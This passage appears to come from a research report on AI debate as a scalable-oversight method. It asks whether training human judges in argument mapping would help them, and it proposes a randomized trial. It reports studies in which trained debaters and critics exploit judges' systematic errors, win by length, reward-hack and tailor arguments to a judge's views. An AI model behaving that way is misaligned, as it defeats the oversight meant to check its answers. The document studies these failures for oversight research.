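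This is good evidence that the way reasoning is presented can help people check it without training. It is weaker evidence about debates, because the diagrams showed how each number led to the next, and readers could check every step with simple arithmetic. Also, nobody was trying to hide the errors, and there were no objections or rebuttals to keep track of.

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, argument maps helped with verbal questions but not visual ones. GPT-5.4 first built a map of its own reasoning, then produced both the diagram and the text from it. This made the comparison of the two formats fair, but the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model maps someone else's argument incorrectly.

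A reader of a ready-made map also depends on whoever drew it. In Cheikes's experiment, 20 people rated the soundness of an argument from another participant's diagram, then read the original article and rated it again. For the Saudi article, which the researchers had written to fit Toulmin's categories, the two ratings were similar. For the health care article, people rated the argument 1.2 points lower when they had seen only the diagram. They also found those diagrams hard to understand, so the researchers think confusion lowered the ratings, rather than insight into the argument's faults.

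If an AI model draws the map, somebody has to check it, because the model could leave out the decisive objection or attach it to the wrong claim. There are a few possibilities:

- The judge could compare the map with the transcript. This takes time, and requires much of the skill that a mapping course teaches.
- Another AI model could check it. This is cheap, but the two models might make the same mistakes.
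- The debaters could check it. Each has a reason to complain if the map misrepresents its case, although neither will complain about a mistake that leaves both cases looking stronger.

*When the Chain Breaks* proposes dividing the work between a program and a person. The results of the program's automatic checks are only suggestions, and the program passes doubtful or probably wrong steps to the person. This saves the person's time, but they might never see an error in a step that the program classifies as safe.

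Having the debaters correct a shared map seems the most promising option, because it uses the conflict between them and requires little of the judge. The judge would still need to know how to read a map, for example that two co-premises support a claim only together. Teaching that would probably take a few hours rather than a semester.

### AI models as judges

An AI judge can read thousands of debates in the time a person needs for one. Developers could train such a judge on people's verdicts, so accurate human judges could matter even if they decided only a small share of debates.

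The first large study of AI judges had mixed results. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had weaker models judge debates between copies of Gemini Pro 1.5, then a leading Google model. Across nine tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic, the judges did better with debate than with consultancy. They also did better with debate than when answering alone, provided the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. When everyone had the same information, debate gave the judges little or no advantage over answering alone.

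Kenton and colleagues suspected that the model judges lacked practice. Developers train models mostly to answer questions directly, so weighing two opposing cases may be unfamiliar to them. The researchers suggested training models specifically to judge debates, much as a course would train human judges.

Elasky and colleagues' 2026 study helps explain when debate works. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or visual logic puzzle, and a second model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then decided whether the solution was right. Using five pairs of models, the researchers compared this setup with one without a critic.

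In three of the five pairs, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting wrong solutions they would otherwise have accepted. The critic made no difference in the other two pairs.

Elasky and colleagues found that in the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the failed pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's claims instead of testing them. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, one of these judges did its own checking in 67% to 82% without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. With only five pairs, the researchers can't separate the effects of the critic's skill and the judge's checking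 from each other or from the models' general ability.

If people behave similarly, drawing a map may not be enough to improve a judge's verdicts, because even an accurate map may only summarise what each side claimed. Mapping courses also teach students to evaluate each claim after drawing the map, and that step may matter more for a debate judge than the drawing.

The study also found that almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and later rebuttals didn't change the judge's accuracy. If that were true for human judges, they would have less need for a map to keep track of a long exchange. But the study's judges could see the whole problem and test the solution themselves, so they depended less on the argument than a person does when judging a debate about a story they can't see.

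Some AI judges also become less accurate after reading a debate. Carro and colleagues had AI models judge the same kinds of debate as their human participants. Before reading a debate, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85% of the time, far more often than people were. Afterwards it was right 79% of the time, though the drop could be due to chance. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. All three small models they tested got worse, and one fell from 72% to 48%.

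Following Rahman and colleagues, they also gave some AI judges true or false beliefs about the topic in advance. Panels of seven such judges were no more accurate than panels of three, probably because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. When judges in these panels discussed their verdicts, outnumbered judges gave in more often when they were right than when they were wrong. The opposite happened in panels of different models.

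The best AI judges scored high, but they already knew most of the answers to Carro's questions. Supervisors need help with questions whose answers nobody knows, so these scores don't show that AI judges could replace people where oversight matters most.

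## Would the gains hold against AI debaters trained to persuade?

The gains would probably hold only in part. A mapping course could make judges more accurate in ordinary debates but help much less once developers reward AI debaters for winning, because the debaters would learn to exploit the mistakes that judges still make after the course. No experiment has yet tested debaters trained this way against people trained to judge them, so the evidence comes from theory and from experiments with AI judges.

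Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) show the problem in its simplest form in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model at Google DeepMind to solve maths problems, and rewarded it whenever a weaker model judged its answer correct. The answers improved at first, but later got worse while the judge's approval kept rising. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that a model learns to earn the reward without doing the task well.

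Two of the researchers, Brown-Cohen and Kenton, hypothesise in a summary with the same title that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless something in the training prevents it. A judge who has finished a mapping course is also a fixed source of reward. If the course removes one weakness, the debaters can get more reward by exploiting another.

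### Where the errors fall

Geoffrey Irving models this problem more precisely in a post for UK AISI. In his model, the judge answers questions from a very large set and is wrong on at most a fraction ε of them, but nobody knows which ones. Repeating a question and averaging the judge's answers can remove random errors, but not systematic ones, because those stay the same each time.

The value of ε depends on whether you count the questions people normally face or the questions that reach the judge once the debaters have learned to play well. Irving warns that these can be very different. Debaters might concentrate on strange questions, most of which fall within the small fraction that people get wrong.

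Suppose judges could face any of 1,000 questions, and the debaters have learned to steer three-quarters of their debates towards 50 of them. The remaining debates are spread evenly over the other 950.

| Questions | Number | Wrong before training | Wrong after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those the debaters favour | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| All others | 950 | 60 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 50 |

Training has halved judges' error rate on a test with randomly chosen questions, raising their accuracy from 90% to 95%. But in actual debates their accuracy rises only from about 38% to 40%, because they still get 80% of the debaters' favoured questions wrong.

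The example assumes that training missed exactly the errors that the debaters exploit. A mapping course might do better because it targets structural errors, which can occur in any subject. For example, a judge could mistake an irrelevant reply for an answer in a debate about bridges or about surgery. Suppose that half the mistakes in each row were structural and training removed them all, leaving 20 wrong answers in the first row and 30 in the second. The test score would again be 95%, but accuracy in debates would be about 69%. Two courses could therefore lead to the same score on an ordinary test but very different accuracy against trained debaters.

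Even 69% might not last, since the debaters could move on to whichever questions were now hardest. Mapping is also unlikely to remove every structural error. Twardy's students never entirely stopped confusing co-premises with separate reasons, and debaters that train on thousands of debates would have many chances to find the mistakes that judges still make.

Still, imperfect judges can be good enough if they make it easier to win with a true answer than a false one. In one test, Kenton and colleagues instructed the model to give wrong answers, but during training it learned to ignore the instruction, and its accuracy rose to about the usual peak. The researchers suspect that solving the problem was easier than defending a wrong solution. Judges who catch more bad arguments would make wrong answers harder still to defend, even if they missed some.

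Irving also proposes a way to tolerate the errors that remain. One debater, Alice, defends a claim, and the other, Bob, attacks it. Bob may overturn the judge's rulings on at most a fraction ε of questions. If both debaters had unlimited ability, Alice could win only with an argument that survives that many errors.

Under this rule, a better average would be useful even if training didn't help judges on the favoured questions. In the example, Bob needs to be able to overturn 100 rulings before training but only 50 afterwards, and this smaller allowance lets more honest arguments survive.

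The difficulty is choosing ε. A reader of Irving's post asked how anyone could measure it when the most important questions have no known answers. Irving suggests comparing judges' answers with those of larger, more expert teams who take more time. Another option is to raise ε until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it a little, though Irving concedes this "isn't amazing". The reader also worried that the rulings relevant to any one debate might be such a tiny share of all possible rulings that Bob could overturn every one of them and defeat an honest Alice.

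### When the debaters draw the map

In the experiments with human judges since 2022, people mostly read a whole exchange and decided who was right. Judges have much less to do in recursive debate. The debaters break the question into smaller claims, choose one to dispute, break that one down, and continue until they reach a claim small enough to check. The judge rules only on that claim. If every claim splits into three and the debaters go down five levels, the judge sees only one of the 243 claims at the bottom of the tree.

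Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of an AI system that writes a large change to a program while a second system reviews it:

1. The reviewer claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
2. The coder traces the function step by step to show that the value is right.
3. The reviewer disputes a single step, which relies on a software library.
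4. The coder cites the library's documentation.
5. The reviewer answers that the program uses a different version of the library from the one in the documentation.

The judge now has to check a version number, and never needs to understand the rest of the code.

As in the OpenAI team's debates about physics puzzles, the debaters have already done much of the work that mapping students learn to do. A judge who only checks a version number has little need for a semester of training. Recursion also makes Irving's worry more serious, because the debaters choose which small claims reach the judge. If people tend to get a certain kind of small claim wrong, mapping the argument above it won't help.

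Someone still has to check that the small claims add up to the large one. The version number settles the dispute only if the two versions behave differently at that step. This is an unstated premise, and mapping students spend weeks learning to find those. The coder has a strong incentive to point out the gap, but may not persuade a judge who can't follow the point. The claims at the bottom of the tree may also be harder to check than a version number. In a debate about history or economic policy, the smallest useful claim could still take a paragraph of argument to support.

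Some designs have no tree. In a 2023 update, Anthropic described debates that run as one continuous conversation, in which the judge evaluates the entire argument instead of a single disputed point. The researchers expected this format to be more robust, but thought that some questions would take a great deal of effort to settle and that others might be impossible. Judges in this format would have to do their own mapping. They would also train extensively on questions with known answers, and learn alongside the debaters. This ongoing training seems a better defence against debaters who adapt than a course that ends before the debates begin.

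So recursion probably reduces the value of mapping skill without removing it. The judge needs less help keeping track of a debate, but still has to recognise when a small claim is irrelevant to the large one.

### What prover-estimator debate changes

Ordinary recursive debate has trouble with obfuscated arguments, in which the honest debater knows that there is a flaw somewhere but can't find it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate so that the honest side doesn't have to. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, explain it in simpler terms:

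1. The prover breaks a claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives a probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. The prover picks one of them and says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. The debaters repeat the process with the chosen claim.

In each round, the judge checks whether the estimator's new probabilities are consistent with its probability for the larger claim. In the last round, the judge decides whether the final claim is true. Later rounds carry larger rewards, so an honest prover that eventually exposes a bad estimate gains more than it lost in all the earlier rounds.

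Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. The prover picks one for the final ruling and says that 90% is too low. Apart from a scaling factor, the prover gains 0.1 if the claim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false, so its average reward is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Saying that 90% is too high also earns zero on average. The prover therefore gains nothing, on average, by hiding a flaw that it can't find itself.

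The drawback is that some honest arguments fail too. If a conclusion needs all ten claims and each independently has a 90% chance of being true, the conclusion has only a 35% chance. To win, an honest prover needs what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a stable argument, one whose conclusion changes little when these probabilities change slightly. If a conclusion needs only two of three independent pieces of evidence, each with a 90% chance of being true, it has about a 97% chance. Beth Barnes, who wrote the 2020 post on obfuscated arguments, commented that the stability condition seems to exclude any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be right. Nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments.

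This makes one part of mapping, working out how claims fit together, more useful to judges. Ten claims at 90% are consistent with a conclusion at 35% if they are independent co-premises that must all be true, and with near certainty if each is a separate, sufficient reason. Anyone checking the estimator's consistency has to know which arrangement applies. Software could do the arithmetic, but only after somebody had worked out the arrangement.

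Judges may also have to decide whether pieces of evidence are independent. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a person who sees three pieces of evidence could tell, and leave the question open. The protocol doesn't check for independence, although its safety depends on it when the prover uses independent evidence to make an argument stable. Mapping would help only partly, because two newspaper reports get separate lines on an argument map even if both reporters relied on the same witness. A course for these judges would also need to teach them to look for shared sources.

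Prover-estimator debate doesn't solve the problem of systematic error either. When a reader asked what would happen if people shared a consistent bias, Irving called this "a big issue" and said it could make the underlying process unsafe even before the debate protocol was applied.

The protocol has also been hard to put into practice. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train small language models to follow it, with larger AI models as judges. The estimator's probabilities didn't reliably improve, and the prover's smaller claims drifted away from the larger ones they were supposed to support. Guan and Hou argue that models can't easily learn from the protocol's incentives. But the largest model they trained had only 8 billion parameters, and they acknowledge that they lacked the computing power for a better test. If more capable debaters' claims also drifted, a judge trained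 in mapping would be well placed to notice.

### What happens when researchers train the debaters

The results so far are fairly encouraging for debate, but every judge was an AI model, so they provide little evidence about trained people.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) describes a small model trained to win debates about short stories against copies of itself. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained on human verdicts from two earlier studies, couldn't read the stories. As the debaters got better at winning, the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Training a consultant to persuade the same judge made the consultant more convincing but didn't make the judge more accurate.

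Debaters quoted almost twice as much from the story after training, while consultants seemed to quote less. Arnesen and colleagues then tried both on a second judge, GPT-4o. The versions of the debater that did best with the first judge also did best with the second, with a correlation of 0.98. For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that the consultants had partly learned the quirks of one judge. Having an opponent may therefore push debaters towards arguments that work on more judges. However, both judges were OpenAI models, so the debaters' arguments could be exploiting a weakness the two share.

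Rebuttals seemed to add little to the judge's accuracy. The judge was right 77% of the time after debates and 75% after reading arguments from two consultants who never saw each other's. If human judges also gained little from rebuttals, a course that helps them keep track of who answered whom would have little room to improve their accuracy. But these debaters were weak by current standards, and better ones might write rebuttals that help judges more.

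Debate rests on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of this in four AI models, which they prompted but didn't train. They first recorded which side each model took on 145 questions of opinion, mostly moral dilemmas, then had the models argue both sides before an AI judge. All four were more persuasive when defending the side they had originally taken.

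That could reflect an advantage for honesty, but the judge may also have shared the debaters' opinions. In debates, the judge chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time, regardless of who was arguing. If its opinions were similar to the debaters', a debater would win more often on its own side even if it argued just as well against its beliefs. The questions had no right answers, so the experiment couldn't measure the judge's accuracy.

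A second AI model compared individual arguments without knowing which side the model that wrote them had originally taken. It rated arguments as clearer and more relevant when they went against the writing model's own view, which Carro and colleagues call a paradox. A course that teaches people to admire well-made arguments could therefore lead them to reward the wrong debater, though mapping courses at least tell students to ask whether each claim is true.

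The models also adapted to their audience, even though they hadn't been trained to win debates. When Carro and colleagues gave a model a description of a judge whose opinions conflicted with its own, the model often chose to defend the judge's side.

The experiment by Kenton and colleagues is the strongest evidence that debate can resist this kind of pressure. They added a critic that earned more reward when the judge rejected the solution, and trained it together with the solver. The share of correct answers on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when they rewarded the solver using the true answers. Adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued. Developers would need that stability when training on questions without known answers, because they couldn't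 tell when to stop.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. When Kenton and colleagues didn't limit the length of its critiques, it soon won almost every debate. Limits of up to 150 words restored the balance but left less room to explain a subtle mistake. The researchers suggest that strong enough judges might make such limits unnecessary. Training people could therefore improve a debate without changing any single verdict, because honest critics could say more if judges weren't swayed by length.

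Kenton and colleagues also tested a weaker judge, with its hidden reasoning turned off and its written answers limited to fewer than 50 words. In the same debate format, its verdicts held up much less well as training went on. This is the closest thing to evidence that better reasoning in a judge still helps against trained debaters. But letting the solver reply to the critic brought the weaker judge's accuracy almost back to the stronger judge's level.

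Arcadia Alignment, a research group, found a similar pattern when it simulated training with a method that takes less compute. It had models write many solutions to each problem and picked those that an AI judge scored highest. On programming problems, stricter selection produced solutions that convinced the judge more often but were correct less often. Adding a critic removed this effect, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. But on formal mathematical proofs, the rebuttal lowered accuracy. Selecting the most effective critiques added almost nothing in any of the three kinds of task, so the benefit came mainly from having a critic at all.

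These are problems with definite answers, which a judge can partly work out alone. An AI judge resembles the models it supervises more than a person does, so human judges could have quite different weaknesses from AI judges. The human judges in the October 2026 experiment faced a capable model, but nobody had trained it to win against them.

People may not have to judge most debates. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect AI judges to provide the rewards, because one attempt at a task can run to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), far too many for a person to read each time. People would write the rules and audit the results. A mapping course might remain more useful in that role, because the debaters would be learning to persuade the AI judge, not the auditors. That protection would weaken if developers used the audits to retrain the judge, because the judge could learn any mistake the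 auditors shared and then reward debaters for exploiting it.

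## What experiment would answer the question?

Researchers could randomly assign people to different kinds of training, then measure how often they pick the right answer in debates they have never seen. If the whole benefit of a mapping course carried over to judging, about 120 people per group would be enough to detect it. If only 30% carried over, the trial would need about 1,400 per group. Before paying for that, researchers should run a much cheaper study to test whether people who are good at analysing arguments also judge debates well.

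### Four groups

The trial would compare four groups:

- The mapping group maps short texts and gets written comments from tutors every week.
- The prose group analyses the same texts, with the same tutors and as much feedback, but explains in ordinary paragraphs what supports what.
- The practice group judges debates and learns the right answer after each one.
- The untrained group only takes the tests.

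Training would last 100 hours over 12 weeks, about as long as the Princeton seminar, so that nobody could blame a disappointing result on too little practice.

| Comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| Mapping and no training | Whether the course helps at all, for any reason, including extra effort |
| Mapping and prose | Whether the diagram helps |
| Mapping and practice | Whether 100 hours of mapping is a better use of time than 100 hours of judging |
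| Prose and no training | Whether analysing arguments helps even without diagrams |

Practice is probably the hardest alternative for mapping to beat. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) suggests that people may learn to tell true news from false better through examples and feedback than through explicit rules. The practice group also trains on the same kind of task as the test, so everyone should get an hour's introduction to the debate format. That would at least keep the other groups from losing points because they don't know the software.

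### Questions that judges can't look up

Khan and colleagues used old science fiction stories that anyone can find online. A judge working at home could now paste the question into a chatbot and get the answer. A new trial should use documents written for it, such as the case file of an invented lawsuit or the records of an invented town. Only the debaters would see the documents, and software would mark the quotations that match them.

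The questions also need to be hard but fair. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* recommends plausible false answers, and questions whose full proof is too long to fit in the debate. Khan and colleagues checked that all the careful readers found the right answer, and dropped any question that half or more of the hurried readers got right. After these and other checks, they had just 200 questions for human judges, since nobody could judge two questions about the same story.

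A new trial would need about 200 test questions too, so that the result doesn't depend on a few odd ones. The practice group would need several hundred more, because 100 hours of practice is 400 debates at 15 minutes each, including time to study the answer. Writing the documents could be one of the largest costs.

The test should cover topics that didn't appear in anyone's training. If the practice group trains on town records and laboratory notebooks, for example, the test could use lawsuits and engineering accidents. Otherwise the practice group might do better just because it had learned how town records work.

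### Strong debaters

The debaters should be the most persuasive AI models available. Irving and Askell warn that researchers who choose debaters at random might conclude that honesty wins, even though more practised debaters would have learned to lie successfully.

Khan and colleagues recommend choosing models by how often they win when they argue both sides, and giving the honest and dishonest debaters the same instructions. Choosing the debaters that produce the highest judge accuracy would be a mistake. In their study, models told to defend a wrong answer sometimes conceded, which lets judges get the debate right without any skill. Some debates should also use debaters selected for persuading people who have taken the mapping course, since AI systems in real use could adapt to their judges.

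Judges would read finished debates rather than question the debaters, so that every group could judge the same transcripts. Khan and colleagues found that this did not reduce accuracy, but the experiment would miss any improvement training makes to the questions judges ask.

### When to test

Everyone would judge 20 debates before the training, 20 just after it and 20 more six months later. The delayed test matters because benefits can fade. *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation through an Online Game Based on the Inoculation Theory* describes a five-day game that made people better at recognising misinformation, but the improvement had disappeared by the follow-up.

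Each debate should appear equally often in all three tests, so that easier debates in a later test aren't mistaken for better judgment. In one study, 1,002 people in India rated news headlines before and after playing *Bad News*, a game in which players spread invented misinformation to learn how it works. They seemed to become better at telling true headlines from false, but everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another set after it, so the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the test with 150 Indian participants, swapped the two sets for half of them, and found no improvement. They found none among those who saw the original order either, so easier headlines may not explain the first result. Still, rotating the debates across the tests is an easy precaution.

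After the main test, judges could read five more debates with a reminder to use what they had learned. If the mapping group improved only with the reminder, its members would have the skill but not think to use it.

### What to measure

Accuracy is the main measure. The others would help to explain it:

- **Calibration.** Michael and colleagues sorted verdicts by stated confidence, compared confidence with actual accuracy in each band, and averaged the gaps. The average gap was 11 percentage points for debates between people and 17 for consultancies with human consultants. The trial could use this measure alongside the Brier score.
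- **Time per verdict.** Rahman and colleagues report an average of about 11 minutes per task, and trained judges may take longer if they draw maps.
- **Structure or fact.** Some debates turn on structure. The debaters agree on the quotations, but one of them gives an irrelevant reply, like the auditor in the Harnley debate. Others turn on a fact, such as whether Harnley had an older bridge. Two researchers should sort the debates independently before any judge sees them.

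Mapping should help more on structural debates than on factual ones. A trial with 120 judges per group could detect the difference if mapping raised accuracy by 10 points on structural debates and not at all on factual ones, but almost certainly not if the gains were 6 and 4 points.

The trial should also test participants on LSAT Logical Reasoning questions before and after training, to check that the mapping course improved their reasoning.

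### Better judgment or general distrust?

A course that teaches people to find flaws might just make them suspicious of everything. In a debate, a judge who distrusts both sides still has to pick one, so distrust mostly shows up as lower confidence. In a consultancy, the judge hears only one argument and can reject it, so each judge should also read 20 consultancies, half of them honest, in both tests after the training. An AI model could question the consultant, as in one version of Khan and colleagues' experiment, so that every judge reads the same exchanges.

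Signal detection theory can separate discernment from distrust. If a smoke alarm misses fires, you can make it more sensitive, but it will then also go off more often when somebody burns toast. To catch more fires without more false alarms, you need an alarm that is better at distinguishing fires from burnt toast.

For a judge in a consultancy, a hit means accepting an honest consultant's answer and a false alarm means accepting a dishonest one's. The measure of discernment, called d′ ("d-prime"), is:

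d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A judge who accepts honest and dishonest consultants equally often has a d′ of zero, however trusting or suspicious that judge is. A second measure, the criterion, records the judge's general readiness to accept:

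c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

A negative c means that the judge leans towards accepting, and a positive c means that the judge leans towards rejecting.

Judges in Rahman and colleagues' study ended up accepting about 84% of honest consultants and 63% of dishonest ones. That gives a d′ of about 0.67 and a c of about −0.66, which means they were far too trusting. The table compares them with two imaginary groups of judges, one more suspicious and one with better discernment.

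| Judges | Honest consultants accepted | Dishonest consultants accepted | d′ | Accuracy if half are honest | Accuracy if 90% are honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues' judges | 84% | 63% | 0.67 | 61% | 79% |
| More suspicious, same discernment | 63% | 37% | 0.67 | 63% | 63% |
| Better discernment, same readiness to accept | 88% | 56% | 1.00 | 66% | 83% |

In an experiment where half the consultants lie, judges who have become more suspicious score 2 points higher, which could look like a benefit of training. But they would score 16 points lower than before if they supervised an AI system that was right 90% of the time. Judges who have become better at telling right answers from wrong ones would do better in both situations.

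People don't always trust consultants too much. In Michael and colleagues' consultancies with GPT-4, judges accepted only 74% of honest consultants and 13% of dishonest ones, so they leaned slightly towards rejection. More suspicion would have made them less accurate even in the experiment.

Research on misinformation shows that general distrust is easily mistaken for discernment. *Good News about Bad News* (Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2020) reported that playing *Bad News* made people rate fake headlines as less reliable, with a medium to large effect. A later reanalysis, which Seabrooke and colleagues summarise, found that the players had become more suspicious of headlines in general but not significantly better at telling true from false. *Beyond Belief* (2026) found a similar pattern in language models. Most of the methods it tested for making models resist misinformation changed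 the models' general readiness to believe claims more than their ability to tell true claims from false ones.

With only ten honest and ten dishonest consultancies per test, some judges will accept all the honest ones, and z(100%) is infinite. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) uses a standard correction, which would replace 100% with 95% here. Even so, a d′ based on 20 verdicts is very rough, so researchers should compare groups rather than individual judges.

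Signal detection analysis matters less for debates. According to *Psychophysical Evaluation of Human Performance in Detecting Digital Face Image Manipulations* (2022), the share of correct answers is usually a good enough measure when people must choose between two options, unless they favour one position, such as the first. Showing the right answer first in half the debates would keep this habit from unfairly helping or hurting any group. If the answers are "true" and "false", as in Rahman and colleagues' study, researchers should also check whether training made judges more inclined to answer "false".

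### How many judges?

This calculation uses illustrative assumptions, not measurements. Suppose untrained judges are right 70% of the time, and judges' true accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Suppose also that mapping raises reasoning skill by half a standard deviation, which is near the top of the range for a semester's course. If all of that gain carried over to judging debates, accuracy would rise by 5 points, to 75%.

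The trial should have an 80% chance of detecting a real gain, and at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The number of independent verdicts needed in each group is then:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and the 0.84 from the 80% target, and p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' accuracies. With accuracies of 0.70 and 0.75, n is 7.85 × 0.3975 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,250 verdicts. If only 30% of the benefit carries over, the gain is 1.5 points and n rises to about 14,400, more than 11 times as many, because the formula divides by the square of the gain.

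Verdicts from the same judge aren't independent, because some judges are more accurate than others. A standard deviation of 10 points in accuracy between judges gives a variance of 0.10², or 0.01. The total variance of a right-or-wrong verdict is 0.70 × 0.30, or 0.21, so the correlation between one judge's verdicts is 0.01 / 0.21, or about 0.05. With 20 debates per judge, this correlation multiplies the number of verdicts needed by 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95.

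| Assumption | Gain in accuracy | Independent verdicts per group | Judges per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a standard deviation, all of it carries over | 5 points | 1,250 | 120 |
| The Princeton estimate of 0.37, all of it carries over | 3.7 points | 2,300 | 225 |
| Half a standard deviation, 30% of it carries over | 1.5 points | 14,400 | 1,400 |

The number of judges needed depends heavily on the spread between them. If the standard deviation were only 5 points, a gain of half a standard deviation would be 2.5 points, and the trial would need about 315 judges per group even with full transfer. Michael and colleagues roughly estimated a spread of 4 to 7 points, though their judges were more accurate and more alike than most people.

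Carro and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 200 participants in total, but they assumed a medium effect. A 5-point gain is about 0.11 standard deviations of a single verdict, less than a quarter of the size researchers usually call medium.

If judging skill is stable, adjusting for each judge's score on the test before training would lower the figures in the table, the first from 120 to about 90. But the figures are for one comparison. Correcting for three would raise 120 to about 160, so researchers should name the main comparison in advance.

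The effect of the diagram would be harder to detect. If it accounted for half of a 5-point gain, the prose group would reach 72.5% and the mapping group 75%, and detecting that difference would take about 470 judges per group. With 120 per group, researchers could determine whether the course works, but probably not whether the diagram contributed.

Even the smallest version, with 120 people in each of the three trained groups, would take 36,000 hours of participants' time for training alone. Training 1,400 per group would take 420,000 hours.

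### A cheaper first stage

Researchers could start by testing 200 people without training them. Each person would answer LSAT Logical Reasoning questions and take a short test of mapping skill, with questions such as "Which claim does this objection attack?" Then they would judge 20 debates. This would take about five hours per person, or 1,000 hours in total.

If the people who analyse arguments best also judge debates best, training in that skill might improve judging, and the size of the correlation gives a rough forecast of how much. Suppose the correlation is 0.3 and argument skill causes the better judging. A course that raises the skill by half a standard deviation would then raise judging by 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15 standard deviations. If the standard deviation between judges is 10 points, that is a gain of 1.5 points, the same as in the 30% case.

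With 20 debates per judge, luck would make the observed correlation smaller than the true one. Under the same illustrative assumptions, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.21. A study of 200 people would have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of about 0.28. If the observed correlation were zero, the study could rule out true values above about 0.2. In practice the study would be a little less precise, because luck also affects scores on the argument tests.

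The forecast could be too high, because intelligence, careful reading and motivation raise both scores, and a mapping course may not change any of them. Researchers should include a vocabulary test and a general reasoning test, and check whether argument skill still predicts judging among people with similar scores on those tests. The forecast could also be too low if the course teaches something that neither argument test measures, such as the habit of checking for unanswered objections.

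A clear correlation would be useful even if training later failed, because a test of argument skill could then help identify good judges without anyone already knowing the right answers to the debates. Irving and Askell ask whether this is possible.

If the correlation were close to zero, the full trial would be hard to justify. Researchers could still run a small trial of practice with feedback, since its benefit doesn't depend on argument skill.

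### What a null result would show

With 120 judges per group, the trial's margin of error would be about 3.6 points either way. Finding no difference between the mapping group and the untrained group would then count strongly against a gain of 5 points but would be compatible with a gain of 1.5. With 1,400 judges per group, the margin would be about 1 point.

The LSAT scores would help explain a null result. If they rose and judge accuracy didn't, the reasoning skill didn't carry over to judging debates. If neither rose, the course was probably badly taught, and the trial would be weak evidence about mapping in general.

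A null result could also mean that skill couldn't have helped judges with these debates. If the honest debater often failed to quote the decisive passage, even an excellent judge would have had to guess. Researchers could check this by asking a few experienced judges to spend an hour on each debate in a sample. If they did no better than untrained judges, the trial would need better debates.

The trial also couldn't show whether mapping helps people set aside a prior belief, because its documents are invented and nobody has strong feelings about an invented lawsuit. That would take a separate test on real controversies, where it is harder to stop judges from knowing or looking up the answer.

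### Results for and against the training

The best result for mapping would be for the mapping group to judge more accurately than both the untrained group and the practice group on subjects that nobody had trained on, and to keep most of that advantage after six months. A larger gain on structural debates would suggest that mapping works for the reason its supporters give. In the consultancies, d′ should stay the same or rise. If mapping also beat prose analysis, there would be a case for teaching people to draw the diagrams.

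If the mapping and prose groups improved equally, argument analysis would be worth teaching, and developers could choose the cheaper form. If mapping beat no training but practice did just as well, most developers should choose practice, because it needs fewer skilled tutors and also produces verdicts.

The trial would count against mapping if the large version found a gain of less than about a point, or if the gain disappeared within six months. It would also count against mapping if accuracy rose only in consultancies and d′ didn't change, because that would mean the judges had only become more suspicious. The worst result would be greater confidence without greater accuracy. Developers would then be better off with untrained judges, because they would be less confident when they were wrong.
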